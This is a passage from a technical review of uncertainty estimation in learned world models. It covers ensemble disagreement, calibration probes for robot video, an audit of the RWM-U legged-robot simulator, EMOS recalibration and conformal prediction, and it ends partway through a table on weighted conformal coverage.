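### When low spread deserves trust

Low spread in a weather ensemble justifies confidence only if the members can diverge as the real atmosphere would. In Selz and Craig's tests, Pangu-Weather and Aurora amplified tiny differences too slowly, so close agreement between their ensemble members could reflect a fault in the model. An RSSM with an attractor would have a more serious fault, because it would shrink differences that persist in the real world.

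Suppose a robot holds a posture one unit from its usual one, but each step of the model moves the predicted posture 10% closer to the usual one. Two ensemble members start at 0.9 and 1.1, 0.2 apart. After 20 steps they are only 0.02 apart, at about 0.12, and the error of their mean has grown from zero to 0.88. Letting each member run its own rollout, as weather services do, does not help because every member moves towards the same wrong posture.

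A developer can test for this by running a simulator from several nearby states with the same actions, encoding the resulting images, and comparing the spread of these codes with the spread in the model's rollouts. If the model's spread grows more slowly, low disagreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

Vakalis made a related comparison for the running cheetah, using futures that differed in their actions instead of their starting states. Five separately trained predictors forecast image features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network whose weights stayed fixed. Under both trained and random actions, the predicted futures of all five were closer together than the real ones and moved towards the training data. However, Vakalis's prespecified joint test for an attractor did not establish one.

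An attractor would also reduce the distance from the training data, so penalising that distance may not solve the problem. Vakalis also found that this kind of penalty transferred poorly between models. Combining the distance with disagreement ranked errors slightly better in the five DINOv2 predictors, but the same formula lowered the rank correlation with error from 0.776 to 0.756 in TD-MPC2 and from 0.417 to 0.388 in LeWorldModel, a video-prediction model trained without rewards.

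### Changes that an ensemble does not notice

Disagreement can also fail to track error when there is no attractor. Disagreement among the five DINOv2 predictors had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error in the predicted features when the actions came from a trained policy. With random actions, the correlation was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Errors in image features may not correspond to errors in the physical world, so Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured physical error directly. They used DINO-WM, which predicts DINOv2 features, on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. They trained three predictors and used a separate network to convert the predicted features into the block's position.

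Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement's rank correlation with physical error fell from 0.56 at one step to 0.22 by step 15. Disagreement kept rising roughly linearly over 50 steps, so they did not reproduce the pattern in *Biased Dreams*. This growth was not very informative, however, because the step number alone ranked physical error as well as disagreement did when they pooled all lead times.

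They then changed the simulated world partway through each of 200 rollouts. At each step, the predictors received the last three real images and predicted one step ahead. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the same rollout without the change.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| High friction between robot and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
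| Sudden shove, at the step when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | 1.04 | 1.13 |

The lighting change did not alter the physics, so the 4% rise in physical error comes from the measurement. The result for the shove is unavoidable, because the predictors had not yet received an image of it. The result for the slippery floor is more troubling, because the floor's effects were visible in the images. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal rollouts went off in only 2% of those on the slippery floor.

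Khan and Šiljak traced this to the predictors' use of past images. They replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. The published DINO-WM model was no less accurate on the slippery floor after this change, so it had not been using the block's motion. In training, the block moved only while the robot pushed it, and the friction never changed, so the current image and the action were nearly enough to predict the next image. Nothing in this training would make the members of an ensemble disagree about a slippery floor, and adding members trained the same way would probably not help.

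The error measured after the next image arrived did respond to the physical changes; for example, it doubled on the slippery floor. But an agent can compute this error only after acting, so it cannot use the error to tell in advance which imagined plan is unreliable.

The study covers one task, and the three predictors were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model. More training could change how often the alarm goes off, but it is less likely to change the explanation, because the published model also ignored the block's motion.

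### Limiting how far imagined returns look ahead

ELVIS takes its uncertainty from estimates of future reward instead of predictions of the next latent state. It plans with an RSSM and trains an ensemble of value functions, which estimate the return from each latent state onwards. If μ is the mean of their estimates and σ their standard deviation, the method computes

score = μ + βσ
λ(t) = λ_max − (λ_max − λ_min) × normalised score
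G(t) = r(t) + γ × [(1 − λ(t)) × μ(t+1) + λ(t) × G(t+1)]

Here β sets the weight of the disagreement, r is the predicted reward, γ is the discount for delay and G is the return used for both learning and planning. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the return comes from further imagined steps instead of the value estimate. A constant λ of 0.95 puts about 60% of the weight beyond ten steps, compared with only 0.1% for a λ of 0.5. Every rollout has the same length, but a high score reduces the influence of its later steps.

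Du and colleagues tested ELVIS on 14 simulated tasks with camera images, using five random seeds. It ranked first or second on every task when compared with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Planning 15 steps ahead gave much higher returns than five, and removing the uncertainty-based λ caused a large drop.

The drop shows that the score is useful, but the benefit may not come from disagreement, because the score also includes the mean value. With β = 1, a state with a mean value of 50 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 51, while a state with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 15. ELVIS would therefore look less far ahead from the first state, even though the value functions' estimates are closer together there. The value functions also learn from the same imagined rollouts, so if an attractor made the imagined rewards too high, they could all learn the same overestimate without disagreeing.

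Du and colleagues also trained the three agents in simulation to spray sand evenly over a surface, then ran each five times on a real robot arm with dust partly blocking the camera's view. The surface roughness was 2.2 mm with ELVIS, 9.3 mm with DreamerV3 and 16.3 mm with TD-MPC2. The systems also differ in memory and planning, so the trials don't isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate.

### A confidence probe for robot video

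Another approach is to learn confidence from prediction errors. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin et al., 2025) introduces C3, which adds a small network, or *probe*, to a video model that predicts what a robot's camera will record after given actions. The probe uses the video model's internal features to predict the probability that the error in each small part of the latent video is below a threshold.

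Mei and colleagues trained three versions of the probe with proper scores, either the Brier score or cross-entropy. One version uses a fixed threshold, another sorts errors into ranges, and the third lets the user choose the threshold. Training with the Brier score over many thresholds is close to training on CRPS. They kept the probe's training from changing the video model, so C3 adds a confidence estimate without making the predicted video more accurate.

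To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into 20 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of predictions that were accurate. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, and the *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap.

| Recorded robot data | Expected calibration error | Maximum calibration error |
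|---|---|---|
| DROID test set, 83 recordings | 0.073 | 0.174 |
| Unfamiliar scenes in the Bridge setup, 50 recordings | 0.100 | 0.171 |

Bridge and DROID are large collections of recordings from real robot arms. Mei and colleagues give the calibration errors for the ordinary Bridge test set of 110 recordings only as a bar chart. They describe these errors as low, and calibration as only slightly worse in the unfamiliar scenes, which had new backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or gripper attachments. None of these changes tests calibration when the same action has a different effect, as it does on the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's experiments.

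A low calibration error doesn't mean that the probe separates good predictions from bad ones, and C3's confidence correlates only modestly with error. On Bridge, the correlation was −0.37 for the fixed threshold and −0.17 for the adjustable one, where −1 would be ideal. On DROID it was −0.15. Mei and colleagues also measured uncertainty by the variance across several videos generated with the same model. This variance had a correlation of 0.42 with error, compared with −0.36 for C3's confidence in the same test. It ranked errors slightly better, but generating the extra videos took much more computation.

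*Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning* (2026) uses a related method. It trains a separate network that uses a world model's rollouts to predict where objects will appear in the image, which makes it possible to check coverage. In a simulated lifting task, the 50% regions for the front camera contained the true location 50% of the time, and the 90% regions did so 89 to 92% of the time. For the side camera, the figures were 45 to 49% and 83 to 89%.

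Mei and colleagues do not break down their calibration errors by lead time. The project page for *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* states only that uncertainty in the example videos increases as they deviate from the recordings. This could happen with a well-calibrated probe, but also with one that is too cautious in early frames and overconfident in later ones. *Learning to Be Uncertain* explicitly trains a video model so that its uncertainty grows with lead time. Growth alone is not enough, because disagreement in DINO-WM grew steadily while becoming worse at ranking errors.

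One of Mei and colleagues' tests suggests that calibration may change when a model feeds its output back in. When they used *diffusion forcing*, which gives each frame its own noise level during generation, the expected calibration error rose to about 0.33 because the probe became underconfident. They suspect that the method's recurrence is responsible. A developer would therefore need to measure C3's calibration at each lead time, using the agent's generation method, before the agent relies on C3 in a long rollout.

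## An audit of a robot world model against recorded motion

Singh verified the Robotic World Model (RWM), a learned simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, against recorded motion, much as weather services verify forecasts. The audit also tested the disagreement signal in RWM-U, the follow-up to RWM. RWM-U is a useful case because policies trained with it have walked on real robots, and its developers have released code, a recording and a trained model.

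### RWM-U and its reward penalty

RWM predicts 45 numbers that describe the robot's motion: the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each of 12 joints. The action is a set of 12 target joint angles, which the robot receives 50 times a second. Li and colleagues trained policies in the model, then ran them on ANYmal D and the Unitree G1 humanoid without further training.

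RWM's training alternates between improving the policy and collecting new data, which can correct the model's mistakes. A model trained on a fixed recording gets no such correction. For this case Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, added an uncertainty estimate, and they later named the result RWM-U. Five output heads share one recurrent network, and each head predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. At every step,

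predicted state = average of the five means
u = spread of the five means

As in MOPO, the method subtracts λu from the reward, where λ is the penalty weight. The paper defines u as a variance, but the code computes a standard deviation, and the first author told Singh that they intended the standard deviation.

The weight λ mattered a great deal on the real robots. With λ = 0.2, policies earned high rewards in the model but walked unsteadily and often collided with things. With λ = 2, the robots stood still or barely moved, while λ = 1 gave stable walking. Li and colleagues also varied the mixture of simulated and real training data for ANYmal D:

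| Policy | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|
| RWM-U, 1 million simulated steps | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| RWM-U, 800,000 simulated and 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| RWM-U, 600,000 simulated and 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| RWM-U, 400,000 simulated and 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| The policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| A policy trained in a physics simulator, with no learned model | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

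They attribute the fall in the third and fourth rows to the real recordings, which contain few failures for the model to learn from. The best mixture clearly beat the policy that collected the data, but its lead over the simulator-trained policy was small.

Li and colleagues show a plot in which disagreement and error rise together, and conclude that disagreement can serve as a "trust metric". They also state that uncertainty is "effectively propagated" over long rollouts, and they interpret the low variances that the heads predict as a sign that the robot's motion has little randomness. They report no correlation or coverage to support these claims. The results on real robots can't substitute for those measurements, because tuning λ can hide an error in the scale of u.

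### Twenty independent trajectories

The released recording has 10,000 steps, or 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground. Singh worked out that it contains ten 20-second episodes, although nothing in the file marks where one ends. At ten points, every joint speed and every command is exactly zero, which happens when a simulator resets the robot, so the recording must be simulated. The robot never falls and follows only about 20 different speed and turning commands.

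Singh rebuilt the model and checked that its outputs and training gradients matched the released code exactly. The comparison showed that the released evaluation code gives the model each command one step late, which raises the released model's error by 55% at one step and by 37% over 32 steps. Without the correction, some of this added error would have looked like a fault in the model.

A long test needs 32 steps of history and 368 steps of forecast. Each episode has room for two such trajectories that do not overlap, so the recording yields 20. A developer could instead start a trajectory at every possible step and collect about 600 per episode, but neighbouring trajectories would share 399 of their 400 steps. One badly predicted moment would then count hundreds of times. This happened in one of Singh's early analyses, which used 3,200 overlapping trajectories that included only four independent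 ones. The worst 5% accounted for 92.6% of the total error, all of it from two short stretches of the recording. Treating the 3,200 as independent would also make the standard error about 28 (√800) times too small.

The number of independent trajectories limits how conclusive any comparison can be. If two methods are equally good, each trajectory is equally likely to favour either one. Four trajectories can produce 16 patterns of winners, so even if one method wins all four, the two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. With ten episodes, the p-value can be as low as 2/1,024, or 0.002. Singh first held out two episodes, which gave only four trajectories, and later retrained the models on five splits so that every episode was held out once.

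A robot's joints move together, so the 45 state variables do not add independent cases. In Singh's data, a test that treated the variables as independent overstated the significance of one result by a factor of about 10¹³.

For the released model, training episodes cannot be separated from unseen ones, because no file records which data it was trained on. Its results may therefore be too favourable, especially at long lead times. In the five-head models that Singh trained, the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps was 35% lower on training episodes than on unseen ones. There was no clear difference at one step.

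Singh also saved 35 decision rules in version control, each intended to fix in advance which verdict a given result would lead to. One rule was saved 2.9 hours after its runs had finished, and Singh withdrew the claim that it was fixed in advance. Some of the others preceded their results by only a few minutes, and the timestamps are Singh's own. The rules still make it harder to choose a favourable lead time after seeing the results, but they do not ensure a sensible lead time. The first rule compared two training methods over eight steps, where they hardly differ, so it could not settle the question.

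### Three reference forecasts

Singh compared the models with three simple forecasts: the average of the training data, the last measured state, and a repeat of the last 27 steps. The repeat suits a trotting robot because one stride lasts 27 steps. The next table gives the root-mean-square error on the four trajectories from the first split, divided by the typical standard deviation of the training data. Each value covers all steps up to the one named.

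| Forecast | 1 step | 8 steps | 100 steps | 368 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt model, rollout training | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Rebuilt model, teacher forcing | 0.09 | 0.31 | 1.04 | 3.79 |
| Released model, possibly trained on these episodes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Last state | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Over 368 steps, the training average scored 0.94 and the repeated stride about 1.1. The repeated stride was no better than the last state, probably because it drifts out of phase with the robot's motion. If the true stride differs from 27 steps by half a step, the repeated stride is off by a quarter of a stride after 368 steps.

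The released model was by far the most accurate over eight steps, but over 368 steps it barely beat the training average. The size of its lead over the last state depends on the error measure. Under the measure in RWM's own evaluation code, the released model scored 0.60 over 368 steps and the last state scored 0.99, a much wider gap than in the table.

Singh found that teacher forcing had 5.9 times the error of rollout training by RWM's measure, over 368 steps on unseen episodes, but the advantage of rollout training is more modest in physical units. Over two seconds, during which the robot walks about 1.5 m, the rollout-trained model misplaced it by 0.51 m and the teacher-forced model by 0.84 m. A simple reference, which assumes that the robot keeps its last measured velocity, had an error of 0.45 m. The rollout-trained model beat this reference only over the full 7.4 seconds.

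The growth rate of small errors helps explain the difference. Singh measured a rate of +0.61 per second for a model trained on one step ahead, −0.43 for one trained on eight steps and −1.38 for one trained on 32. Over two seconds, a small error therefore grows 3.4-fold in the first model and shrinks to 42% of its original size in the second.

A negative growth rate did not guarantee accuracy, as Wang also found for TD-MPC2. Of the 17 simulators in Singh's main group that did worse than the last state at 100 steps, 15 had a growth rate of zero or below. The released model had a growth rate of +0.70 but was accurate at short lead times.

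### How well disagreement ranks errors

The released model's disagreement and error have a rank correlation of +0.90 when the first 100 steps of each rollout are pooled, but pooling inflates the correlation. Singh therefore compared disagreement with a step counter, and disagreement ranked errors better at every lead time from eight steps on. With both the rollout and the step number held constant, the correlation between disagreement and error was +0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.58. Disagreement therefore contains information about the current prediction, though much less than +0.90 suggests.

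Another signal that needs no extra model computation is the size of the change the model predicts for the next step, since fast movements are often harder to predict. On 70 shorter trajectories, disagreement's rank correlation with error was 0.28 higher than this signal's. On the 20 long trajectories, the test fixed in advance was inconclusive about which was better. On unseen episodes, disagreement in Singh's own five-head models also ranked errors better than the step counter at all four lead times tested.

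In a later test, Singh allowed each rollout a limited number of corrections, each of which replaced the predicted state with the true one. Although disagreement had given a good ranking, making the corrections when it was high did no better than making the same number on a fixed schedule.

### Spread that is too small at every lead time

The released model's disagreement had the wrong scale even at one step, and the shortfall grew with lead time:

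| Steps | Average error / average spread | Coverage within one spread | Coverage within two spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 16.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10.0% | 19.8% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7.0% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Calibrated, normal errors | 0.80 | 68% | 95% |

The spread would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times over 100 steps and 42 times over 368 steps to restore 68% coverage. Singh traced the shortfall to several causes.

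Disagreement among the five heads misses any mistake they all share. One step ahead, before any error had accumulated, the released model's squared error was 174 times what its spread implied. The factor was 7.6 for Singh's own five-head models and 2.6 for five separately trained networks.

Sharing parameters also limits how much the heads can differ. Each head shares 89% of its parameters with the others, including the recurrent memory, so any information the memory has lost is missing from all five predictions. Replacing the heads with five separate networks halved the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps. Some of that gain may come from size, because the separate networks have 3.5 times as many parameters in total. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the ratio improved by a factor of 1.8, which is too small a change to confirm with four trajectories.

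The largest cause of the growth with lead time is that the evaluation code averages the five heads' predictions at every step and feeds the average back to all of them. Suppose the heads drift by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 mm per step, while the real robot drifts by 1.5 mm. If all the heads restart from the average at every step, their spread stays at 1.6 mm, but after 100 steps the error is 150 mm, about 95 times the spread. If each head continues from its own prediction, the heads end up between −200 and +200 mm, with a spread of 158 mm, close to the error. Letting each head continue from its own prediction is equivalent to keeping each particle with one network in PETS.

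When Singh rolled out each head separately, the released model's coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. The CRPS also improved, so the gain did not come only from a wider spread. The next table compares this result with other ensembles. Its last column gives the coverage that a calibrated ensemble of the same size would reach if its members and the outcomes were normally distributed. This coverage is below 68% because a spread estimated from so few members is often too small, and their average also has some error.

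| Ensemble, each member rolled out separately | Independent trajectories | Coverage over 100 steps | Calibrated ensemble of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, five heads | 20 | 33% | 59% |
| Singh's models, five heads, unseen episodes | 20 | 42% | 59% |
| Three separate networks, unseen episodes | 20 | 48% | 52% |
| Five separate networks, unseen episodes | 4 | 60% | 59% |

Separate networks with separate rollouts therefore come close to the best coverage possible for ensembles this small, although the result for five networks is based on only four trajectories.

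These tests contradict the claim that RWM-U propagates uncertainty effectively, at least for the released evaluation code. Singh did not test the code that trains policies, which instead follows one head for each imagined robot.

### A loss that drives the predicted variance to zero

Each head also predicts a variance σ², which should represent the randomness of the robot's motion. In the released model, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error at one step and 11,683 times smaller over 100 steps. Singh explains this from the training loss. The code draws a random prediction μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal random number, and penalises its squared distance from the outcome y:

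(μ + σε − y)² = (μ − y)² + 2(μ − y)σε + σ²ε²

The average of ε is zero, so the middle term disappears on average. The average of ε² is one, which leaves

E = (μ − y)² + σ²

Any σ above zero increases the loss, however much the outcomes vary. If y has mean m and variance v, the average loss is (μ − m)² + v + σ², which is lowest when μ = m and σ = 0. A model therefore scores best by predicting the mean with no spread, even when the outcomes are random. Scoring an ensemble by the average error of its members has the same flaw.

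The usual alternative is the normal likelihood. Apart from a constant, its loss is

log σ + (μ − y)²/(2σ²)

With this loss, a small σ makes every error add more to the total, and the average loss is lowest when σ² equals the mean squared error. If the root-mean-square error is 2, the average loss is 2.0 for σ = 1, 1.2 for σ = 2 and 1.5 for σ = 4.

Singh tested the explanation on artificial data with known noise. With RWM-U's loss, the predicted standard deviation was 22 times too small and did not track changes in the noise. With the likelihood, which the released code includes as an unused option, the predicted standard deviation was 0.98 times the true value on average.

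The low variances therefore do not show that the robot's motion has little randomness. However, switching to a likelihood loss did not solve the problem for the robot. Coverage on unseen episodes was 43% at one step and 10% over 100 steps, and the predicted variance was nearly the same for every input. The fault does not directly affect RWM-U's policies, because the reward penalty uses only disagreement.

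### Rescaling by lead time

A developer who has only the released model can still correct its spread from past errors. Singh did this separately for each lead time:

1. Divide each past error by the spread predicted for it.
2. Find the value that 68% of these ratios do not exceed.
3. Multiply future spreads at that lead time by this value.

For example, if the value is 31, a spread of 0.01 becomes an interval of ±0.31.

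Singh fitted the multipliers on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, holding out each episode in turn. For the released model, coverage came within ten percentage points of 68% at all six lead times, and the CRPS over 100 steps fell from 0.66 to 0.58. Large errors were still more common than the corrected spread implied. Intervals of twice that spread contained 84% of outcomes over 100 steps instead of 95%, so outcomes fell outside them about three times as often as they should have. The errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a multiplier cannot change the shape of a distribution.

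For models tested on episodes they had not trained on, coverage at 100 steps was 67% when pooled over all five splits, almost exactly on target. But Singh also checked 180 combinations of multiplier, test case and lead time, and only 72 were close enough to count as calibrated. The pooled figure can be on target even when individual cases are not. For example, coverage of 50% in half the cases and 84% in the other half also averages 67%. Under the rule fixed in advance, rescaling had not restored calibration.

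Multipliers fitted on one model did not transfer to another either. A robotics team would need to refit them after each retraining, just as ECMWF needs to check the size of its perturbations when it changes the forecast model.

### From predictions to policies

A reward penalty can still work when the spread has the wrong scale, and Li and colleagues never claimed that RWM-U's spread gives calibrated intervals. But tuning λ cannot correct a scale error that grows along the rollout, so the penalty is too small at later steps relative to earlier ones. The effect may be small in practice, since Singh found that correcting the spread at each lead time did not change the order of the total penalties.

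*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* trained no policies, so it could not measure how much the miscalibration hurts a robot's performance. In a later audit, Singh trained policies inside 33 versions of the simulator and tested them in a separate, hand-built physics model of ANYmal D. The scale of disagreement seemed to matter there. While RWM-U's released policy walked, the heads of the released model disagreed by 0.46 on average. In simulators that Singh trained from scratch, they disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04. With the same λ, a policy trained in one of these learned to cut its imagined episodes from 228 steps to one, because the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. Singh's from-scratch simulators also had other faults, including too little training, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

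More accurate predictions did not ensure better policies. Singh briefly trained 18 copies of the released model on new data from the physics model. All 18 then had lower errors at one and eight steps, but 13 no longer produced policies that could walk.

One likely reason is that a policy in training visits states that are absent from the recording. Singh measured how far the imagined states and commands of several policies lay from the training data. For policies that later fell, the distance was 6.6 to 7.9 times that of RWM-U's released policy. The recording also contains no falls. In Singh's single-network simulators, at most 0.2% of imagined episodes ended in a fall, while the same policies fell in every test in the physics model. Coverage measured on a recording of steady trotting is weak evidence about predictions in such states.

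All of this evidence comes from one simulated robot with one gait. Singh trained most models on about 8,000 recorded steps, or 0.13% of the 6 million that Li and colleagues report for RWM. No other group has repeated the audit. The size of the multipliers may well be specific to this robot, but the zero-variance result follows from the loss alone, so it applies to any model trained on the squared error of its own random draws.

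## Recalibration and coverage guarantees

A developer can correct a miscalibrated forecast without retraining the model by using past errors to adjust its output. Weather services do this routinely and call it *post-processing*. Every such correction assumes that future errors will resemble past ones in some respect, and the methods differ mainly in what they assume.

### Regression on past forecasts

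A standard method is *nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression*, also called ensemble model output statistics or EMOS. It replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution:

mean = a + b × ensemble mean
variance = c + d × ensemble variance

The coefficients a and b correct bias, while c and d, which can't be negative, correct the spread. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) chooses the values that minimize average CRPS over recent forecasts. It gives each ensemble member its own b when the members come from different sources, and uses a single b when they are interchangeable.

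The value of d shows whether the spread contains information about the error. Suppose an unbiased ensemble has a spread of 1 on half of all days and 3 on the other half:

| Mean squared error when spread is 1 | Mean squared error when spread is 3 | c | d | Spread is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 0 | 4 | Informative, but half the size it should be |
| 4 | 8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Partly informative |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Uninformative |

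In the last row, the corrected forecast has a standard deviation of 2.24 every day, whatever the ensemble's spread. Something similar happened with two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. For one date in May 2000, the fit to the previous 40 days gave c = 5.74 and d = 0.00, so the stated uncertainty was 2.4 millibars regardless of the spread. Over those 40 days, the correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 over the whole six months.

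A small d can have other causes. If the spread is perfectly informative but ten times too large, d is 0.01 and c is zero, so it is better to compare c with d × ensemble variance than to look at d alone. Redundant members can also hide the information in the spread. Three of the five members in the pressure ensemble started from analyses by the same US centre and were almost copies of each other. When Gneiting and colleagues removed members that received negative weights and recalculated the spread, d was above zero on most days.

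The method assumes that the relation between ensemble and error stays the same from the training period to the forecast. The corrected forecasts were overconfident with fewer than 30 days of training data and slowly lost skill as the training period grew beyond about 45 days, probably because the model's biases changed with the season.

The relation also changes with lead time. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) therefore fits a separate regression for each grid cell and lead time, and *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) describes separate fits for each site and lead time as common practice. By analogy, a robotics team could fit the four numbers at each step of a rollout. At the step where d × ensemble variance becomes negligible compared with c, ensemble disagreement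 stops adding information beyond the record of past errors.

A normal distribution may also have the wrong shape. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared EMOS for wind speed forecasts with quantile regression, which estimates each percentile directly. EMOS predicted the 95th percentile significantly worse after day seven, and the gap widened with lead time. A likely reason is that EMOS fixes the shape of the distribution in advance.

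### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. Its simplest version, *split conformal prediction*, works as follows:

1. Set aside n past cases that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case a score that measures how wrong the prediction was, such as the absolute error or the error divided by the ensemble spread.
3. Find the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable rate of misses.
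4. For a new prediction, issue the interval of all outcomes whose score would be no larger than this.

With 20 cases and a 90% target, k is 19 (18.9 rounded up). If the score is the absolute error and the 19th smallest score is 12 cm, the interval is the prediction ± 12 cm. Singh's rescaling of RWM-U's spread followed nearly the same steps.

The guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, which means that every ordering of the 21 cases is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks, so it has a 19/21 (90.5%) chance of being among the lowest 19. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model will have wide intervals. With only eight past cases, k is nine, and there is no ninth score, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine past cases, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99.

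This 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. With 20 cases in each calibration set, about 5% of sets would give a true coverage below 78%. As with Singh's pooled coverage, coverage can also be poor in particular conditions, such as on icy ground, even when the average is 90%.

### Covering a whole rollout

Intervals that each cover 90% of outcomes at a single step generally cover fewer than 90% of whole rollouts. If misses at 50 steps were independent, the real trajectory would stay inside all 50 intervals only 0.5% of the time. One remedy is to divide the 10% miss rate equally among the steps, so that each interval has a miss rate of 0.2%. The probability of a miss anywhere in the rollout is then at most 10%, but this takes at least 499 calibration trajectories.

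A developer can use fewer trajectories by giving each one a single score, its largest error at any step. Nine trajectories are then enough for a 90% guarantee over the whole rollout, but the same margin applies at every step, so an error of 35 cm at step 50 leads to a margin of 35 cm at step 1. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a score that weights the steps differently. For example, if typical errors are 1 cm at step 1 and 20 cm at step 50, a developer can divide each error by the typical error for its step before taking the largest. A threshold of 1.75 then gives margins of 1.75 cm at step 1 and 35 cm at step 50.

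As in Singh's audit, the steps of one episode are not independent, so they should not count as separate calibration cases. As an extreme example, suppose that all errors in an episode have the same size, but the size varies between episodes. Four episodes of 1,000 steps give 4,000 scores. For a 90% target, the procedure picks the 3,601st smallest, which is the error of the worst episode. A fifth episode is worse than all four with a probability of one in five, so coverage is 80% instead of 90%, and when the interval misses, it misses every step of the episode. Counting episodes instead gives n = 4, which is too few for a 90% interval.

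Greenbury and colleagues followed this principle when they applied split conformal prediction to their 100-step fluid rollouts. They treated each simulated trajectory as one calibration case and built the intervals from the mean and standard deviation of the ten ensemble members, without retraining the models. But calibrating on whole trajectories does not help beyond their last step, because the distribution of states may keep changing.

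### A certificate for the trust horizon

*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (Wang, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the trust horizon itself. The method multiplies the whole error curve by a safety factor, then computes a horizon from the error budget. The score for each past audit of a model is the smallest factor, no less than one, that keeps the certified horizon from exceeding the measured one. For example, if the curve allows seven steps but the real error passes the tolerance after five, the factor must be large enough to remove at least two steps.

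In Wang's audits, which used simulated tasks where a robot pushes or picks up objects, the safety factor was exactly 1.0. The budget was already cautious enough, so the conformal step changed none of the horizons. None of the 50 audits overstated the horizon. If the true rate of overstatement were 5.8%, 50 audits would all avoid it 5% of the time, so 5.8% is the 95% upper bound. Wang also ran 86 finer checks without a failure, which would lower the bound to 3.4% if they were independent. Wang correctly rejects that calculation because checks within one audit are related. The 50 audits may not be fully independent either, since 27 of them belong to three groups with the same model label.

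The certified horizon was also close enough to the measured horizon to be useful. The median ratio of certified to measured horizon was 0.67, and the two were equal in 27% of checks. But the horizons were at most eight steps long, and the tolerance applied to errors in the latent code, so the result is not direct evidence about long rollouts or physical errors.

Wang also proves that a certificate for an exactly equivariant model remains valid when the scene is rotated, if the real dynamics have the same symmetry. In a three-dimensional task, three equivariant models calibrated on one range of orientations never overstated the horizon in the other ranges. An ordinary network overstated it in 40% of cases after calibration on one range and in 11% after calibration on four. A second ordinary network was safe but more conservative. In a two-dimensional task, ordinary networks did as well as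 equivariant ones.

The certificate was not shown to improve planning. With the first trained model, planning worked best three to four steps ahead, which was also where the error reached the tolerance. Wang repeated the test with ten models and did not find the same match. Three failed at every planning depth, and the best depth for the others varied from two to eight steps. The correlation between certified horizon and best depth was −0.15, although ten models are too few to rule out a link. Wang also found that replacing the robot's actions with zeros left the one-step error unchanged. The model was therefore barely using the actions, so it could have a valid horizon and still help little in choosing between them.

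### When the agent changes its policy

A weather forecast does not affect the weather, so last year's forecast errors are a reasonable guide to this year's. When a robot changes its policy, its model has to make different predictions, which may be harder even if the model and the physics stay the same.

Suppose a recording contains 95 gentle pushes, with errors below 1 cm, and 5 hard pushes, with errors of 2 to 6 cm. A 90% interval calibrated on this recording is narrower than ±1 cm. If half of a new policy's pushes are hard, the interval will miss the outcome of every hard push.

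*Weighted conformal prediction* corrects this by counting each calibration case according to how common it is under the new policy:

weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

A hard push has a weight of 50%/5% = 10, and a gentle push has a weight of 50%/95% = 0.53. The five hard pushes now carry half the total weight, and the interval widens to the largest of their errors. Weighting also reduces the *effective sample size*, which is (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w. Here it falls from 100 to 19 because a few heavily weighted cases determine the result.

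Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this with DINO-WM on 192 one-step transitions, recorded over 15 episodes of a real Franka robot arm picking, pushing and folding. The score was the error in the predicted image features, and larger arm movements usually had larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.82. To imitate a change of policy, they oversampled small movements for calibration and large ones for testing. They learned the weights by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart by movement size, which requires no outcomes from the new policy.

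Coverage of the 90% prediction sets was as follows:

| Strength of shift | No weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped | Effective sample size without cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
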